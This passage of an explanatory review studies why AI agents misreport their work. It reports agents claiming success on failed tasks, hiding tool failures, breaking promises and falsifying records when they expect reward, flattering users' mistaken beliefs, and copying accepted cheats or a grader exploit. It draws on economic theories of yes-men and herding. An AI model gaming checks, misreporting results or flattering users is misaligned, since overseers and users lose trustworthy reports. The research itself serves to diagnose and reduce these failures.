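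The agents skipped the harder parts of tasks and avoided testing whether a finished product worked from start to finish, even though such a test is the most likely to reveal a flaw. Both habits make failures harder to notice, as the incentive account predicts. But an agent is also most likely to misjudge its own work on the difficult parts, so the pattern is only suggestive evidence for that account.

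More direct evidence comes from an experiment on o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). If a model has learned to pursue reward, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the reward change. To test this, the researchers took an early and a late checkpoint (versions of the model saved partway through training) from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. The documents for one copy described an OpenAI grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that wants honesty, while those for the other described the reverse.

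Each copy then received a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using it. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time if they had described one that rewards honesty. The early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The documents also affected the late checkpoint much more than the early one in a second task, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

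Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time, so it had apparently been acting as if completion earned reward. More encouragingly, once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, less often than the early checkpoint did. The documents mentioned honesty so often that they probably made both checkpoints more honest in general, but that would not explain why the gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

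Training seems to have made the models more sensitive to graders in particular. A more capable model could simply learn more from the documents it reads, so Højmark and colleagues checked for this with harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law, the models sided increasingly with the grader over the course of training. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the models' reactions changed comparatively little.

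This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make honesty depend on what a model thinks will be rewarded. It comes from a single training run, though, and concerns broken promises and falsified records rather than final reports on failed work. It does not show how many of the false claims on OverclaimBench arise this way.

### Unnoticed failures, carelessness and imitation

An agent may also report success because it has not recognized the failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked a model for facts it could get only from a tool, such as a bank balance, and made the tool return nothing usable. In some cases the tool returned an error. In others it reported success but returned garbled text such as "#Zx!!" instead of the balance. A dishonest response might invent a balance, present the garbled text as the answer or blame a made-up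 policy.

Under ordinary instructions, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when it reported success but had blacked out the value. Sethi and colleagues then told the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and listed what counts as a failure. This reduced the overall rate to 0.87%. An instruction to verify the tool's output, without the status line, reduced it only to 6.5%. The model apparently needed a recognized way to report failure as well as a reminder to look for it.

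These results fit a weaker version of the incentive account, in which training has taught the model to supply an answer by default and the status line gives it a permitted alternative. They are hard to reconcile with a strong drive to look successful, which should not disappear because of one extra line in the prompt.

Agents don't always report failure honestly, even when they receive a clear error message. The broken tools in Guo and colleagues' experiments also returned error messages, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro hid the broken file reader in half of its attempts. Sethi and colleagues obtained their main results from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model in the same family. Guo and colleagues' agents had longer tasks, stricter answer formats and other places to look for an answer, any of which could explain why the results differ. Three of Guo and colleagues' models still hid problems in 25% to 50%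 of attempts when they were explicitly told not to guess and to report anomalies. Redwood Research describes an agent that ran a script to set up some new computers, received error messages and reported that the job was done. When asked later, it acknowledged that the script had failed.

Carelessness could explain some of the false claims of a full review on OverclaimBench, where an agent must remember what it has read. This seems especially plausible when the agent relies on subagents, since Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. In a separate experiment with six models, agents that had to use subagents touched more files, but when they still missed some, they failed to disclose this 83% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. But agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that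 had read nearly all of it. If agents were merely losing track, false claims should be most common when only a file or two is left.

Agents may also report success because they imitate the human-written text they first learn from, in which people usually announce work when they have finished it. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that agents fall back on a habit of giving fluent, complete-looking answers when a tool fails. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* offers a related explanation that involves training but does not require a grader ever to have rewarded a false report. If the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported, training would not have taught them to report unfinished work differently.

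### Telling the explanations apart

A developer could test the role of incentives by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, rewarding one based on hidden tests and the other based on a judge that reads its report. If false success reports become more common only in the second copy, the judge-based reward is responsible. If both copies write them from the start and training makes little difference, imitation is the better explanation.

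Carelessness needs a different test, because a careless agent should err in both directions, sometimes reporting a gap when it has read every file. OverclaimBench does not count such reports, since it puts every review that touched all the files into one category, but someone could look for them in its logs.

Researchers could also vary what the agent knows when it writes its report. With the hanging plugin, they could add a line to the log stating that OpenCode still hangs at startup. If the agent then admits the failure, it had probably overlooked it before. If it still claims success, researchers could change its beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, to test whether it is pursuing reward or acting out of habit.

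The remedy depends on whether the agent knows it failed. A company can deal with unnoticed failures cheaply by making its tools report errors plainly and giving agents a standard way to pass them on. But if the agent knows about the failure and expects to gain by hiding it, clearer error messages will do little, and the developer has to change what the grader rewards.

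## Agreeing with the evaluator: the theory of yes-men

An evaluator who wants to reward accurate reports needs something to compare them with, ideally the facts. If she never learns the facts, she has only her own opinion. Prendergast showed that a firm in this position ends up paying workers to agree with their managers, even if nobody there wants flattery.

### Why a firm pays for agreement

The economist Robin Hanson explains the basic model in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. A manager has to estimate a number, such as how many weeks late a project will finish. A worker can investigate and form his own estimate, which is more accurate the harder he works. The manager has an estimate too, but a rougher one. These two estimates are the only information anyone will ever have about the number, so the manager has to reward effort by paying the worker more the closer his estimate comes to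 hers.

This does encourage effort, because both estimates depend on the true number, so a worker who gets closer to the truth will usually get closer to the manager's estimate as well. But he also picks up hints about what she thinks, perhaps from her remarks in meetings, which help him predict her estimate, including its mistakes. He therefore earns more by moving his report towards what the hints suggest. The manager could correct for this if she knew exactly what he had heard, but she doesn't, so she loses part of what he found out.

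### A worked example

Suppose the project's true delay averages 0 weeks and has a variance of 1. The worker's signal, w, and the manager's signal, m, each equal the true delay plus a separate error. The worker also hears a rumour, h, which is m plus a third error. The three errors are independent and normal, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1.

If the worker's pay falls with the squared gap between his report and m, he should report his best prediction of m. With normal variables this is a weighted sum, aw + bh, and the best weights leave a prediction error that is uncorrelated with both w and h. The variance of w is 2, from the truth and his error. The variance of h is 3, from the truth, the manager's error and the rumour's error. The covariance of w and h is 1, because they share only the truth. The manager's signal has a covariance of 1 with w but 2 with h, because h contains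 her error as well as the truth. The weights must therefore satisfy

2a + b = 1 and a + 3b = 2,

which gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.6. The worker reports 0.2w + 0.6h.

Now suppose the true delay becomes known later and his pay depends on that instead. The truth has a covariance of 1 with each signal, so the second equation becomes a + 3b = 1, and he reports 0.4w + 0.2h. His report changes only because he no longer gains by reproducing the manager's error. Say his own work points to a delay of two weeks (w = 2), but he hears a rumour that the manager expects the project to finish a week early (h = −1). He now reports a delay of 0.6 weeks. When his pay depended on agreement, he would have reported a finish 0.2 weeks early.

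He still gives the rumour some weight, and he should, because the manager's view is evidence about the truth. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, argue similarly that people may follow an instruction that conflicts with their own evidence because the instruction contains information. So agreeing with the manager makes someone a yes-man only when the pay rule leads him to agree more than the evidence justifies.

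The table compares four arrangements. The report's error is its average squared distance from the truth. The last column gives the variance that remains after the manager combines the report with her own signal. Without a report, this variance would be 0.5.

| The worker's pay depends on matching | He reports | Error of the report | Manager's remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| the manager | 0.2w + 0.6h | 0.80 | 0.48 |
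| the manager and the truth, equally | 0.3w + 0.4h | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| the truth | 0.4w + 0.2h | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| the manager, but he has heard no rumour | 0.5w | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Paying the worker for agreement makes his report nearly useless to the manager, since it reduces her uncertainty only from 0.5 to 0.48. The last row shows that keeping her estimate secret from him can also solve the problem, because his best guess at her estimate is then the same as his best guess at the truth.

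The rumour also weakens his reason to investigate. Without it, investigating reduces his expected squared distance from the manager's signal from 2 to 1.5. With it, relying on the rumour alone reduces the distance to 0.67, and investigating as well only reduces it to 0.6. The firm would have to make his pay 7.5 times as sensitive to the distance to reward investigation as much as before.

### Weak incentives and centralised decisions

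Changing the size of the bonus does not remove the slant. In the example, the weights stay at 0.2 and 0.6 whatever the bonus. A worker on a flat wage has no reason to slant his report, but he also has no reason to investigate. Prendergast shows that a firm may still do best to give up incentive pay so that reports stay honest. If the worker also cares about being right, a smaller bonus reduces the slant because his concern for accuracy then counts for more. The second row of the table shows his report when the two motives are equally strong.

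The inefficiencies in Prendergast's model arise even when workers are indifferent to risk. The model therefore doesn't rely on a common explanation for weak incentives, which is that cautious workers want extra compensation when their pay depends partly on luck.

They also affect who makes the decisions. A manager who received w itself would give it the same weight as her own signal. When she receives 0.2w + 0.6h, she can subtract 0.6m and divide by 0.2, which leaves w plus three times the rumour's error. The error variance of this estimate is 10, compared with 1 for her own signal, so she should give her own signal ten times as much weight and largely decide alone. Prendergast therefore expects firms with this problem to centralise decisions more than they otherwise would.

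Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that the firm can get both effort and truthful reports from the worker with optimally designed contracts, which they call integrity contracts. The worked example can illustrate how. The manager could ask for w and h separately, calculate 0.2w + 0.6h herself and pay the worker according to how close the result comes to her own signal. He could not gain by misstating either number, and she would learn w. However, some pairs of lies would cancel out and pay just as well, so this simple version works only if he tells the truth when he has nothing to gain by lying.

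### Measuring the result instead

In this model, there is no reason to reward agreement once somebody measures the result independently of the manager's opinion, and rewarding outcomes removes the incentive to be a yes-man. Suppose a user blames the network for the hanging plugin, but the real cause is elsewhere. If a hidden test starts the plugin in OpenCode, the agent gains nothing by agreeing with the user and rewriting the network code. This works only if the reward depends on the result itself, since experts rewarded for their reputation may slant their reports even when the truth comes out later.

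Hanson has long favoured prediction markets, which pay people for forecasts that turn out to be right. Econlib quotes him as saying that projects with deadlines often go badly after reviews in which people said all was well. Prediction markets suit deadlines because everyone eventually finds out whether the team met them. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that gives participants a reason to reveal their beliefs about questions whose outcomes nobody observes.

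Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of 'Yes Men'*, argues that companies that rely on yes-men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government, where this discipline is weak or absent. But owners can learn little from an annual loss about which of a thousand reports was slanted. Bankruptcy may eventually remove a badly run firm, but it doesn't give managers a way to reward an honest subordinate.

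Prendergast's model also fits real managers poorly in one respect. It implies that a manager should hide her opinion until the worker has reported, but Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias that bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. He suggests that they may be asserting dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them, which would give them good reason to make their opinions known.

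Adding another layer of supervision can therefore create the same problem again. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, study supervisors who favour some employees over others. They argue that firms respond with rigid promotion rules and pay that depends less on performance, partly because checking the supervisors' decisions directly can create yes-men. An AI developer who evaluates one judging model by its agreement with another has a similar problem, since both models may make the same mistake.

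### When success means approval

The yes-man incentive returns if a task counts as a success whenever a human rater or a judging model approves of the result. It returns in part if the grade combines approval with correctness, as in the second row of the table. Even an automatic test can bring it back if the person who wrote the test shared the user's mistaken theory.

This incentive slants final reports towards whatever the evaluator believes, which need not be that the work succeeded. If the user thinks the plugin should be easy to repair, the agent gains by reporting a repair, but if she is convinced nobody can repair it, the agent gains by giving up too readily or by doubting a repair that works. A judging model that gives higher scores to confident closing messages whatever the outcome creates a different incentive: the agent gains by claiming success regardless of what anyone expected.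 The yes-man incentive produces false success reports mainly because people who set a task usually expect it to succeed.

There is much more evidence on agreement in conversation than in final reports. Researchers call a language model sycophantic if it agrees with users at the expense of accuracy. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) found this behaviour in all five AI assistants it tested, across four kinds of writing task. Developers had trained such assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. In the comparison data Anthropic examined, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

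Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how much this kind of training increases agreement. In idealised form, the training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time and every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction. If each extra point multiplies an answer's probability by 2.7 before rescaling, agreement rises to about 40%. The effect is much smaller for models that are sure of the facts before this training. A model that agreed only 1% of the time at the start would reach just 2.7%.

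Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers per question that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, so the reward models favoured the correction on most of them. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As they chose from more answers, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

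Prendergast's model fits best when a user rates the answers to her own question. If she has a false belief, the AI can see it in her message, and she will probably score the answers by it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophancy than training on ratings by other people. They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, a penalty on answers that agree with a false belief. They have not tested this penalty in training, and it requires a detector that recognises agreement even when the answer only implies it. The AI may learn to exploit the detector's errors during training.

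Comparing answers also resembles running a small tournament. Cummins and Nyman (2013), in *Yes Men in Tournaments*, model employees who gather private information for an investment decision and whose pay depends on how they rank against one another. The competition can make them agree too much with preconceived notions. The problem is milder if the firm pays each employee under an individual contract, or if the uncertainties they face are strongly correlated. The parallel is loose, but it suggests that scoring each answer against a fixed standard may be safer than asking a rater which of two answers they prefer. Two attempts by the same model at the same question tend to share their uncertainty, which should make the problem milder when raters compare them.

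### Are models trained on checkable tasks less sycophantic?

If approval causes sycophancy, models trained mainly on tasks with checkable answers should show less of it. Developers trained DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, mainly by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) argues that a reward model that predicts people's preferences may encourage convincing but false reasoning, whereas a reward for the correct answer alone gives no credit for pleasing the reader. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that reasoning models were consistently less sycophantic than ordinary chat models. The chat models tended to accept a user's assumptions at once, while the reasoning models gave in more gradually. But the reasoning models sometimes built elaborate explanations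 on a false premise that they should have rejected.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the reward, because reasoning models are also better at working out whether the user is right. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, studied how much this ability matters. They asked eight recent models 200 questions with extended reasoning switched off. In each conversation, the user then insisted three times on an answer, which was wrong wherever the question had a known answer. The table shows how often the models ended up endorsing the user's answer, excluding conversations where they endorsed it at the start.

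| What the user insists on | Share of conversations in which the model ends up endorsing it |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a simple factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact value for something that nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
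| A personal choice | 77.0% |

The two kinds of puzzle question were paired and shared the same clues, so the difference between 6.4% and 29.7% comes from how hard the user's answer was to check. When the answer was harder to check, models agreed with the user in 3.5% of conversations if they could reliably solve the puzzle, and in 35.5% if they could not. Most of this agreement therefore looks like reliance on someone who seems to know better, which can be reasonable. In the worked example, if the variance of the worker's error rises from 1 to 9, the weight he should give the rumour rises from 0.2 to 0.31, even when his pay depends only on the truth. The 3.5% is better evidence of a yes-man incentive, because those models could have found the right answer.

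Yang and colleagues then gave two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the maximum time to reason. Both solved nearly all the harder puzzles, and neither adopted the user's wrong answer in any of the 1,196 conversations about puzzles and equations. On personal choices, Sonnet 5 endorsed the user's preference 25% of the time, down from 44%, but GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at around 90%. Because the experiment changed only the amount of reasoning and not the training, it shows the value of being able to check an answer, but not that rewards for correct answers made the models less eager to please. A model that has learned to work out the right answer may still seek approval when there is no right answer.

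*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) uses a distinction from social psychology between following others because they may be right and following them to gain acceptance or avoid rejection. Its experiments vary whether others can see the model's answer, whether an evaluation follows and whether the relationship will continue. None of these conditions makes the others' opinion more likely to be correct, so a model that conforms more because of them is responding to something other than evidence. The personal choices in Yang and colleagues' experiment are harder to interpret, because they had no correct answer and supporting someone's decision need not be dishonest.

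These results suggest that a user's theory will do the least damage when the agent can easily test it. An agent that can start the plugin with the network disconnected can find out whether the network is to blame. An agent writing a research summary for someone with a favourite hypothesis may have no such test, and a grader who shares the hypothesis will not supply one. Insistence seems to matter less than the opinion itself. In Yang and colleagues' conversations, 84% of the final endorsements first appeared after the user's first push, and emotional appeals and false arguments worked no better than plain repetition. Yang and colleagues recommend asking a question without suggesting an answer, which is also what Prendergast's manager should do. A developer could apply the same idea to final reports by having a second copy of the model write them from the agent's log, with the user's messages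 about what she thinks is wrong removed.

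## Saying what is expected: career concerns and herding

Measuring results removes the reason to be a yes-man, but experts who want to look able may still slant their reports, because an honest report can make them look less able than a safe one. The theory begins with Holmström's model of a manager who works partly to look able, though this manager writes no reports.

### Effort that fools nobody

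In a two-period version of Holmström's model, the manager's output in each period is the sum of his ability, his effort and luck. Neither he nor his employers know his ability. After the first period, the employers subtract the effort they think he made, which leaves ability plus luck, and move their estimate of his ability part of the way towards this remainder. If ability and luck follow normal distributions, the fraction of the way is

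λ = variance of ability / (variance of ability + variance of luck).

In the second period he has no later wage to influence, so everyone expects him to make no extra effort, and his wage equals the new estimate of his ability. One more unit of effort in the first period therefore raises his later wage by λ. Suppose that making e units of effort is as bad for him as losing e²/2 in wages, so that a small increase in effort is as bad as losing e per unit. If he values later wages as much as present ones, he stops at e = λ. The firm gains 1 from each unit, so effort is worthwhile up to e = 1. When ability and luck vary equally, λ is 0.5, and he makes half that effort.

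The employers allow for this effort by subtracting 0.5 from his output, so it gains him nothing on average. But if he made no effort, they would still subtract 0.5, and their estimate of his ability would drop by 0.25. He would lose 0.25 in wages to save 0.125 in effort. In *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, Heinsalu (2018) fixed some mathematical errors in the original and found that its results stay qualitatively the same.

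The same arithmetic applies if the effort only makes the work look better. Suppose evaluators have learned that final reports usually leave out two problems. If an agent has two problems and lists both, evaluators will assume it has four. The agent does better by leaving them out, as other agents do, even though the omission deceives nobody.

Holmström also considered a manager whose talent is judging which investments will pay off. Such a manager may turn down a good investment because its result would reveal how good his judgment is. Later models of reputation mostly concern this kind of talent, which is closer to an AI agent's ability to tell whether its work succeeded.

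### Sharing the blame

Scharfstein and Stein modeled two managers who decide, one after the other, whether to make the same kind of investment. Each gets a private signal about whether it will pay off. Able managers get informative signals and the others get noise, but neither manager knows which type he is. The second manager sees what the first decided, and employers judge both once the result is known.

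The crucial assumption is that able managers tend to see the same thing. In an extreme case, half of all managers are able, and every able manager sees the same sign, which is right 80% of the time. The others might as well toss a coin. The investment is equally likely to be good or bad. The first manager has invested, but the second manager's own sign is bad. If employers assume that both managers follow their own signs, they will put the probability that the second one is able at:

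| The second manager | If he turns out right | If he turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| invests as well | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| declines | 0.53 | 0.13 |

A manager who is wrong alone looks worse than one who makes the same mistake as a colleague, because two able managers would see the same sign and agree even when it misled them. If the first manager's sign is good and the second's is bad, the second thinks the investment has an even chance of succeeding. Investing gives him an average standing of 0.56 and declining gives him 0.33, so he invests and keeps the bad sign to himself. Employers who understand this learn nothing from his choice, and their estimate of his ability stays at one half.

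If able managers' errors were independent, this advantage would disappear. The second manager's standing would be 0.62 if he was right and 0.29 if he was wrong, whatever his colleague had done, so with even odds he would be indifferent. Scharfstein and Stein concluded that herding requires shared errors. In a comment on their article, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this holds only when the odds are even. If the investment had a 60% chance of success before anyone looked, the two conflicting signs cancel and return the chance to 60%. The second manager's expected standing is then 0.48 if he invests and 0.42 if he declines. If enough managers decide in turn, herding becomes certain whatever the starting odds.

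People may also copy others without caring about their own reputation. In models of statistical herding, which economists developed in the early 1990s, investors risk their own money and copy earlier choices because those choices contain information. After enough people have chosen the same way, one more person's private information cannot outweigh those choices.

### When the truth comes out

Reputation can distort a report even when there is no colleague to copy. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of reputational cheap talk, an expert gets a sign about the outcome and makes a report, and an evaluator who knows the outcome then judges her. The simplest version has two outcomes, success and failure. An expert of ability t gets the right sign with probability (1 + t)/2, so her sign is right half the time if her ability is 0 and always right if it is 1. She doesn't know her own ability, but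 everyone knows the average, Et.

Suppose the evaluator believes that she reports her sign truthfully. The evaluator will think better of her if the report matches the outcome and worse of her if it does not. She therefore wants to name whichever outcome is more likely. If q is the probability of success before she looks, the odds of success after a sign of failure are

q/(1 − q) × (1 − Et)/(1 + Et).

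She reports failure only if these odds are no better than even, which requires q to be at most (1 + Et)/2. By the same reasoning, she reports success after a sign of success only if q is at least (1 − Et)/2. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium only when q lies between these two limits.

With an average ability of 0.5, signs are right 75% of the time and the limits are 25% and 75%. Suppose that 90% of tasks succeed and the expert sees a sign of failure. She sees a wrong sign of failure in 22.5% of all tasks and a correct one in 7.5%. Success is still three times as likely as failure, so she reports success. She would also report success after a sign of success, so the evaluator learns nothing from her report about the task or about her.

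The loss can be large even though "success" is usually the right answer. The task has failed in 25% of cases when her sign indicates failure, but in only 3.6% when it indicates success. Someone deciding which results to check by hand would want to know which group a task belongs to. The expert gains nothing on average by hiding her sign, because Bayesian evaluators give her the same average reputation whether she is informative or not.

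When a worker's information can take many values, he won't report it exactly even if the prior odds are moderate. In the delayed project from the previous section, suppose the expected delay is 0 weeks and the worker's reading is as much error as truth. If his reading is two weeks, his best estimate of the delay is one week. An evaluator who wants to know how able he is will compare his reading with the actual delay, so he would like her to think his reading was one week. If she believes what he says, he says one. If she learns to double his figures, he halves them again. There is still an equilibrium in which he says only whether he expects the project to be later or earlier than usual. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) found in a related model that at most two messages survive, so experts can convey the direction of their information but not its strength.

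Experts still report truthfully if nobody has a prior expectation for them to lean towards. They also do so if they see either the exact truth or pure noise, and there are so many possible answers that any answer other than the one they saw is certain to be wrong. A report that names the line of code where the plugin hangs comes close to this second case, since an agent that had not found the fault would be unlikely to guess the line. Experts who know their own ability may instead exaggerate how far their views are from the prior expectation. They do this if the evaluator expects them to state their best estimate, because more able experts tend to hold more extreme views.

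### Which rewards have this effect

The binary example suggests how an agent might learn to leave out a warning. Suppose nearly all its training tasks succeed. After repairing the plugin, the agent sees one unexplained timeout before OpenCode starts. The timeout makes failure more likely than before, but "done" is still the safer report.

By contrast, an agent that has watched the plugin hang on every attempt has a sign that is almost always right, which moves the upper limit for truth-telling close to 100%. An expert whose reputation depends on being right would admit that failure, because the evaluator is about to see it. The theory therefore explains missing warnings better than it explains claims of success on work the agent knows is broken.

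A reward from hidden tests alone does not create this incentive, because the wording of the report does not affect the reward. The theory fits best when a rater or judging model uses both the report and the result to score how competent the agent seems, or when users form an opinion of an agent over many tasks. If the evaluator never learns the result, honesty is even harder to sustain, and is possible only when success and failure are equally likely beforehand. When success is more likely than failure, able experts see signs of success more often than others do, so reporting success makes an expert look able.

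A fixed reward rule can produce the same silence even when the agent has no reputation to protect. If a trainer gives a reward of 1 for a correct report of success or failure and 0 for an incorrect one, the agent will again report the more likely outcome. But a trainer, unlike a labour market, can commit to a larger reward for correctly reporting failure. In the example with 90% success, any reward between 3 and 27 for a correct report of failure makes the expert report both signs truthfully. This is safe for an expert who only forecasts, but an agent that also does the task could get more reward by deliberately failing and reporting the failure accurately, unless the reward for success itself is large enough.

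It is also unclear how often training tasks end in success. When training compares several attempts at a task, the agent learns nothing if every attempt passes, so developers have reason to choose tasks that it often fails. If that brings the success rate below 75%, an expert with signs of the same quality would report them truthfully. The rate could be much higher in the worked examples that a model imitates earlier in training, or in everyday use. Where failure is the usual outcome, the slant reverses, and the safe report is that the task cannot be done.

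### A laboratory test

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the binary model with 94 people at Bocconi University in Milan. Each ball had a coloured shell and a hidden core, each blue or orange, and came from one of two equally likely urns. In the informative urn, every shell matched its core, while in the other, shells gave no information about cores. A reporter saw the shell of one ball and reported a colour to an evaluator. The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the probability that the ball came from the informative urn. The reporter's pay was proportional to this estimate.

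These numbers match the example above, with an average ability of 0.5 and a limit of 75%. In some rounds 60% of the cores were blue, so truthful reporting could be an equilibrium, as could always saying "blue". In other rounds 80% were blue, and the only equilibrium was always saying "blue". To keep the game simple, the experimenters let reporters lie only about an orange shell and had them choose a plan before seeing the ball. Everyone played 64 rounds with changing partners.

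After practice, reporters chose the truthful plan 49% of the time when 60% of cores were blue and 37% of the time when 80% were. The theory predicts a drop, but a sharp limit would have produced a much larger one. About 41% of the reporters mostly misreported in both conditions. Another 30% told the truth in both, though this lowered the average estimate they received by about 10 points out of 100 when 80% of cores were blue. Only 15% switched from truth to misreporting as the odds changed. Meloso and colleagues suggest that the consistently truthful people disliked lying. An agent could acquire a similar habit from training, but continued training on rewards that favour the safe report might gradually remove it.

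The evaluators departed from the theory in a different way, by judging wrong reports of "blue" too harshly. Such a report is weak evidence of a bad urn if the reporter may have seen an orange shell and hidden it. Misreporting was more common when 80% of cores were blue, so evaluators should have punished wrong reports less in that condition. Given how reporters behaved, the correct probability of an informative urn after such an error was 44%, but the evaluators' average estimate was 30%. When 60% of cores were blue, their average estimate was 35%, closer to the correct 40%. They seem to have treated accurate reports as honest and inaccurate ones as lies.

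Meloso and colleagues then replaced the evaluators with a computer that always took reports at face value and updated correctly on the result. The share of truthful plans rose by 17 percentage points, to about two thirds, with 60% blue cores, but did not rise with 80%. When the computer instead started with no assumption about the reporters' honesty and learned from experience, people behaved as they had with human evaluators. A judging model that takes reports at face value and then checks them against the result resembles the first computer. The experiment suggests that such a judge would encourage honesty about uncertain tasks but do little for tasks that almost always succeed.

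### Do AI agents herd?

Language models often give up correct answers when other models disagree with them. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) measured this in 23 models with publicly available weights. When the other models all gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned their correct answers on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of questions that required them to recall a fact in their own words. Making a model less likely to change its answer has a drawback, because a model that never does so can't be corrected when it is wrong.

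*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that larger and more accurate models conform less to a wrong majority and that harder tasks produce more conformity. Earlier studies summarized in *CONCAT* (2026) found that confident models resist better and that repeating a wrong answer makes it more persuasive. Statistical herding predicts this pattern, since a model with weak evidence of its own should rely more on others. Reputational herding predicts it too, because lower average ability in the binary model narrows the range of odds in which experts tell the truth. The results therefore don't distinguish between the two. *CONCAT* also notes that most experiments use either a unanimous group or a controlled opposition, whereas real teams of agents produce a mixture of answers.

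A larger set of experiments comes closer to testing the choice between a visible failure and a false success. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave about 20,000 agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to fit a test, so an honest agent had to accept a visible failure. Agents that could not complete the task were supposed to write "ABORT" and explain why.

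When agents built on GPT-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it could see an accepted cheat.

Agents that copy a teammate's cheat resemble Scharfstein and Stein's second manager, who copies the first because he expects evaluators to excuse a mistake that others share. Copying offers him no protection once the evaluator has condemned the first manager's choice, so if agents copied for the same reason, rejecting a cheat should stop its spread. In two of Vaid's experiments, some agents still cheated after a rejection. In one, agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate,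 and copying fell from 96% to 68%. In the other, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

The 34% is hard to interpret because some agents cheat without seeing an example. With an empty record, the share was 6% in one experiment and 44% in another where agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The 68% after a penalty is more informative. Vaid also kept the models' weights fixed, so no agent could earn a reward by looking able. Any effect of reputation therefore came through habits from earlier training.

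Two simpler explanations fit better. The first is that agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission. In their written reasoning, they often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying, and they copied less often when it was removed. The second is that agents can see from the record a method that works when every honest solution fails. Among agents working alone, seeing a working cheat from an unnamed source raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and attributing the cheat to a teammate whose work had been accepted did not raise it further. Most of the copying did not depend on a teammate. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents repeated it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate.

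Researchers could test for reputational herding directly by telling some agents that the evaluator will excuse an error the whole team makes, and telling others that it will judge each agent separately. Only an agent concerned with blame should copy its teammates more in the first group. Researchers would also need to look at final reports, since Vaid measured whether agents cheated on the code but not whether they described it honestly.

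Competition can also spread cheating. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematics problems. They had solved 37 correctly when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the exploit had spread through their shared library and the agents had "solved" the other 34. Some were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure. They had an obvious reason to copy the exploit, since the grader was still accepting it.

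An honest teammate can slow the spread of cheating by warning the others early. In Vaid's experiments, a warning in the team chat named the faulty test and repeated the rule. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the earlier cheat had passed, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and letting warnings reach the team before then.

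## Why checking outcomes does not bring out "I don't know"

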